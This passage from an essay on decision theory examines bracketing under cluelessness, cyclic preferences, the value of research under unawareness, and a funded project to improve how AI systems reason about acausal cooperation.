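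Suppose she learns that there won't be any threats. Each person near a stranger then gains between 0.003 and 0.3, so under bottom-up bracketing she sets nobody aside. The total effect is between −48 and +249, so she has no verdict. Top-down bracketing doesn't help either, because some of the largest groups favour refusing and others favour cooperating. The same thing happens if threats exist but harm different people from those the strangers help. Some people then clearly gain, others clearly lose, and she can't tell which effect is larger.

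She therefore gets clear guidance from bracketing only if the possible benefits and harms fall on the same distant people, and she has no obvious way to find out whether they do. A judge of the cluelessness competition expected a similar problem with malaria donations, which seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

### Should people or totals come first?

The two versions can disagree. In this case from Kollin and colleagues, the agent has no idea which of two states is actual.

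| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Act B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

The numbers are the welfare of three people. In either state, the total is 20 under B and 11 under A. But either act might be the better one for the second person, and the same is true of the third, so in bottom-up bracketing the agent sets both aside and chooses A because it is better for the first person. Kollin and colleagues think it is wrong to choose an act with a lower total in every state, so they prefer the top-down version, which selects B.

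*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), which shared second place in the competition (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*), defends choosing A. It argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Given what the agent knows, the first person could complain about B, and neither of the others could complain about either act. Adding up welfare first can also hide what happens to people. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines infinitely many people, one at every whole-number level of welfare, negative and positive. If everyone rises by 100 levels, everyone is better off, but the overall pattern is unchanged because there is still exactly one person at each level.

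Kagan's case is a good reason to keep track of individuals, but it doesn't show that the agent should ignore two people when she knows that B helps one of them enormously. Acausal coordination could easily have this structure if cooperating were sure to help one of two civilisations and the altruist didn't know which.

One judge's worry about how we identify people arises even in this case. Suppose "Twiggy" names whoever would have 20 if the agent chose B. Choosing A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, so Twiggy has a complaint too. This difficulty is serious when the people affected are future generations, whose identities depend on what we do, but less serious when they are distant people who already exist.

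DiGiovanni, who helped write *Bracketing Cluelessness*, had earlier raised two doubts about this kind of approach. The first is that we can group effects in many ways. A donor could say she is confident about saving a child and clueless about everything else. She could equally say she is confident that the donation makes one particular wonderful future less likely, and clueless about everything else. *Impartial Partially* replies that we should group all effects by the person whose life they affect, so the donor can't choose a grouping to suit her conclusion. That removes much of the arbitrariness, although Kollin and colleagues suggest that grouping by regions of space and time may work better when we can't identify who will exist.

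DiGiovanni's other doubt is that the effects the donor sets aside still matter, so the remaining reason seems less urgent than it would if those effects were known to balance. *Impartial Partially* answers that ordinary risks don't seem to reduce urgency in this way. We still think it urgent to save a life if doing so has an equal chance of causing an enormous benefit or an enormous harm. But the equal chances give the donor grounds for assigning those further effects an expected value of zero, and a clueless donor has no such grounds.

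### Preferences that go round in a circle

Both versions of bracketing can rank options in a circle. In one example, two people's welfare depends on which of two states is actual, and the agent again has no idea which one is.

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

When she compares A with B, she sets the second person aside and prefers A. She prefers B to C for the same reason. But C has a higher total than A in both states, so she prefers C to A.

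Suppose she has A, and a trader will offer her a slightly worse version of A, then B, then C. She looks ahead and sees that she would take C at the last offer, so at the second offer she would take B to avoid ending up with C. Her choice at the first offer is therefore between B and the worse version of A. She prefers even the worse version of A to B, so she accepts it, although she could have kept A.

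Kollin and colleagues respond that she should first discard any plan that is worse, under every probability function, than another plan she could carry out. This rules out the worse version of A, because waiting for C is better. She then uses bracketing to choose between B and C, and picks B. This stops the trader from exploiting her, but she ends up with B even though bracketing ranks the worse version of A above it. They accept this because they think bracketing should never override a comparison that is clear overall.

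"The Expected Value of Acausal Coordination under Unawareness" draws less confident conclusions about choices that involve learning. An altruist might learn enough about a group of people that she no longer has to set them aside, but the paper's rule may not always recommend that she investigate, even when it seems obvious that she should.

### Does more thought help?

The usual argument for research is that it preserves options. If the altruist investigates first, she can still cooperate later, or decline if cooperation turns out to be harmful.

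Suppose there are no threats, and d is either 0.1, which makes cooperating worth +249, or 0.001, which makes it worth −48. She can say only that the probability of d being 0.1 is between 10% and 90%.

| Option | Favourable case has probability 10% | Favourable case has probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse now | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate now | −18.3 | +219.3 |
| Find out d, then decide | +24.9 | +224.1 |

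She can't compare cooperating now with refusing now, but doing research first is better than both under every admissible probability, as long as the research uses up less than 4.8. If her real situation were like this, unawareness would make only some of her options incomparable, and she should do research.

The argument also assumes that she can find out d, that waiting removes no options, and that the research has no large effects of its own. DiGiovanni mainly disputes the last assumption. DiGiovanni's summary *Cluelessness* (2026) rejects "punting to the future" for much the same reasons as it rejects trying to steer events that fix the long-run future. It argues that we can't control our effects precisely enough, and that we picture the possible results too coarsely to compare them. If the side effects of research could be worth anything between −50 and +50, finding out first would be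 worth between −25.1 and +274.1, and she could no longer compare it with refusing.

This reply seems stronger against founding a research institute than against an afternoon of private reading. An institute might spread dangerous ideas, recruit people who act rashly or change how companies build AI systems. A person reading alone could also have large effects eventually, but it is harder to point to evidence that those effects would be bad. DiGiovanni grants that people who think the argument doesn't undermine saving resources or other cautious strategies should choose those strategies over interventions that depend on arbitrary guesses.

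With acausal cooperation, some research could also do harm. The altruist would benefit from learning how strongly agents are correlated in general. But learning what particular strangers have chosen could destroy the correlation she hoped to use, as the postal worker's prediction did in Oesterheld's letter game. Studying the strangers' threats could expose her to those threats.

Information can harm the person who receives it even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In standard models, an agent can't expect to do worse by receiving free information, because she can always ignore it. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that this can fail when the agent is unaware of some possibilities. She has correct probabilities for the events she is aware of and understands her actions and payoffs, but her unawareness can make her misinterpret what she learns and act on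 the mistake.

For example, suppose the altruist gives the favourable value of d a probability of 10%, so she refuses to cooperate. Then she reads a survey which seems to show that people with very different values respond alike to the case for ECL, and she decides to cooperate. It hasn't occurred to her that the researchers might have repeated the survey until they got this result. If they did, she would have read the same thing whatever the value of d, and the probability is still 10%. In that case, reading the survey has lowered her expected result from 0 to −18.3.

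She can't assume research is safe just because she can ignore the results, since she would have to know when to ignore them. This doesn't make research a bad idea in general.

### Shaping how AI systems reason

Waiting is also less attractive if someone else will settle the question in the meantime. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen argue in a Manifund funding proposal that early AI systems could settle it by accident. They plan to test methods for improving how AI systems reason about decision theory, and to persuade AI companies to use the ones that work. Their first aim is to reduce unjustified leanings towards CDT.

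They think AI systems are likely to lean towards CDT. Most training in which AI systems learn by playing against one another rewards behaviour that fits CDT. Ordinary game theory assumes CDT, and many academics defend it. Companies might also deliberately train systems to follow it, because this could make the systems easier to control.

An early leaning toward one decision theory might then last. A follower of CDT who can influence her successors will want them to reason in much the same way, so greater intelligence won't necessarily change how they reason. The leaning could also affect people, since few know much about decision theory and asking a language model is far easier than asking an expert.

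Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen believe the stakes are very high. If people keep control of AI, their systems could lose all of humanity's resources by handling acausal interactions badly, or multiply the value humanity creates by handling them well. If people lose control, a cooperative AI might still benefit distant civilisations that share some of our values. The team might also work on safe Pareto improvements, or on preventing AI systems from learning or revealing harmful information about acausal interactions.

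Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the project, called it very promising. He worried mainly that the subject is so difficult that the team might make no progress, and that even progress might not help because the work is "sign uncertain". He still thought it was good for some people to work on it, and he trusted this team to consider the trade-offs. He later gave the project the rest of the money he had available for grants.

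The running example supports Larsen's concern. An AI system that follows CDT refuses to cooperate, which is worth 0. Switching to EDT and cooperating would be worth +249 under the original numbers, but −51 if threats are common or if only like-minded agents are correlated with the system. The proposal warns that CDT followers are open to acausal exploitation. That may be true when a simulator can make them doubt whether they are the original, but they are poor targets for a distant agent who can't affect them physically.

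Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen acknowledge that the lock-in argument also applies to other theories. If they moved AI systems towards EDT and were wrong, that mistake could last too. They say they want people and AI systems to reflect carefully before settling on any theory. Their argument is therefore much stronger for helping AI systems reason well and keep an open mind than for making them favour a particular answer.

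Wei Dai doubts that anyone will solve decision theory well enough in time. If he is right, that counts against relying on a finished theory, but makes it more important to keep early systems from locking in an unfinished one. The team has since moved in this direction, concentrating on measuring and improving how language models reason about questions with no answer key, such as those in philosophy. It is also developing a model that criticises arguments, which could expose mistakes in the case for acausal cooperation as easily as in the case against it.

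### Tests of language models

Anyone who wants to influence AI systems in this way needs to know the systems' current views and how well they reason. In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper, Nguyen and others released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. The team uses it to distinguish how well a model understands the theories (its skill) from which theory it favours (its attitude). When they wrote their proposal, they considered AI systems bad at decision theory and expected them to remain worse at it than at persuasion or prediction.

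To study how attitudes arise, they also proposed training language models to play games such as the prisoner's dilemma against themselves. This should teach the models to act as CDT recommends in those games. The experiment would then test whether the models' stated opinions about decision theory had also changed. If so, companies could be giving AI systems a view on decision theory without intending to.

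*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan 2025) focuses on whether models can predict one another when they can't communicate and their interests partly conflict. In a comment on another study, Chan says that some recent models think about superrationality when they play such games, and that this seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies. Cooperating with different models is harder, because a model that simply expects others to reason as it does may cooperate while they defect. Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5 has this weakness. Companies have released much more capable models since then, so current models may not have it.

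The earlier twin's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate, shows why skill and attitude need to develop together. Suppose a model follows EDT and assigns a 90% probability to another model matching its choice. Its expected payoff is 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the other model actually chooses independently and is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating yields 1.5 on average and defecting yields 3. A model that favours EDT but overestimates its similarity to others would do worse here than one that follows CDT.
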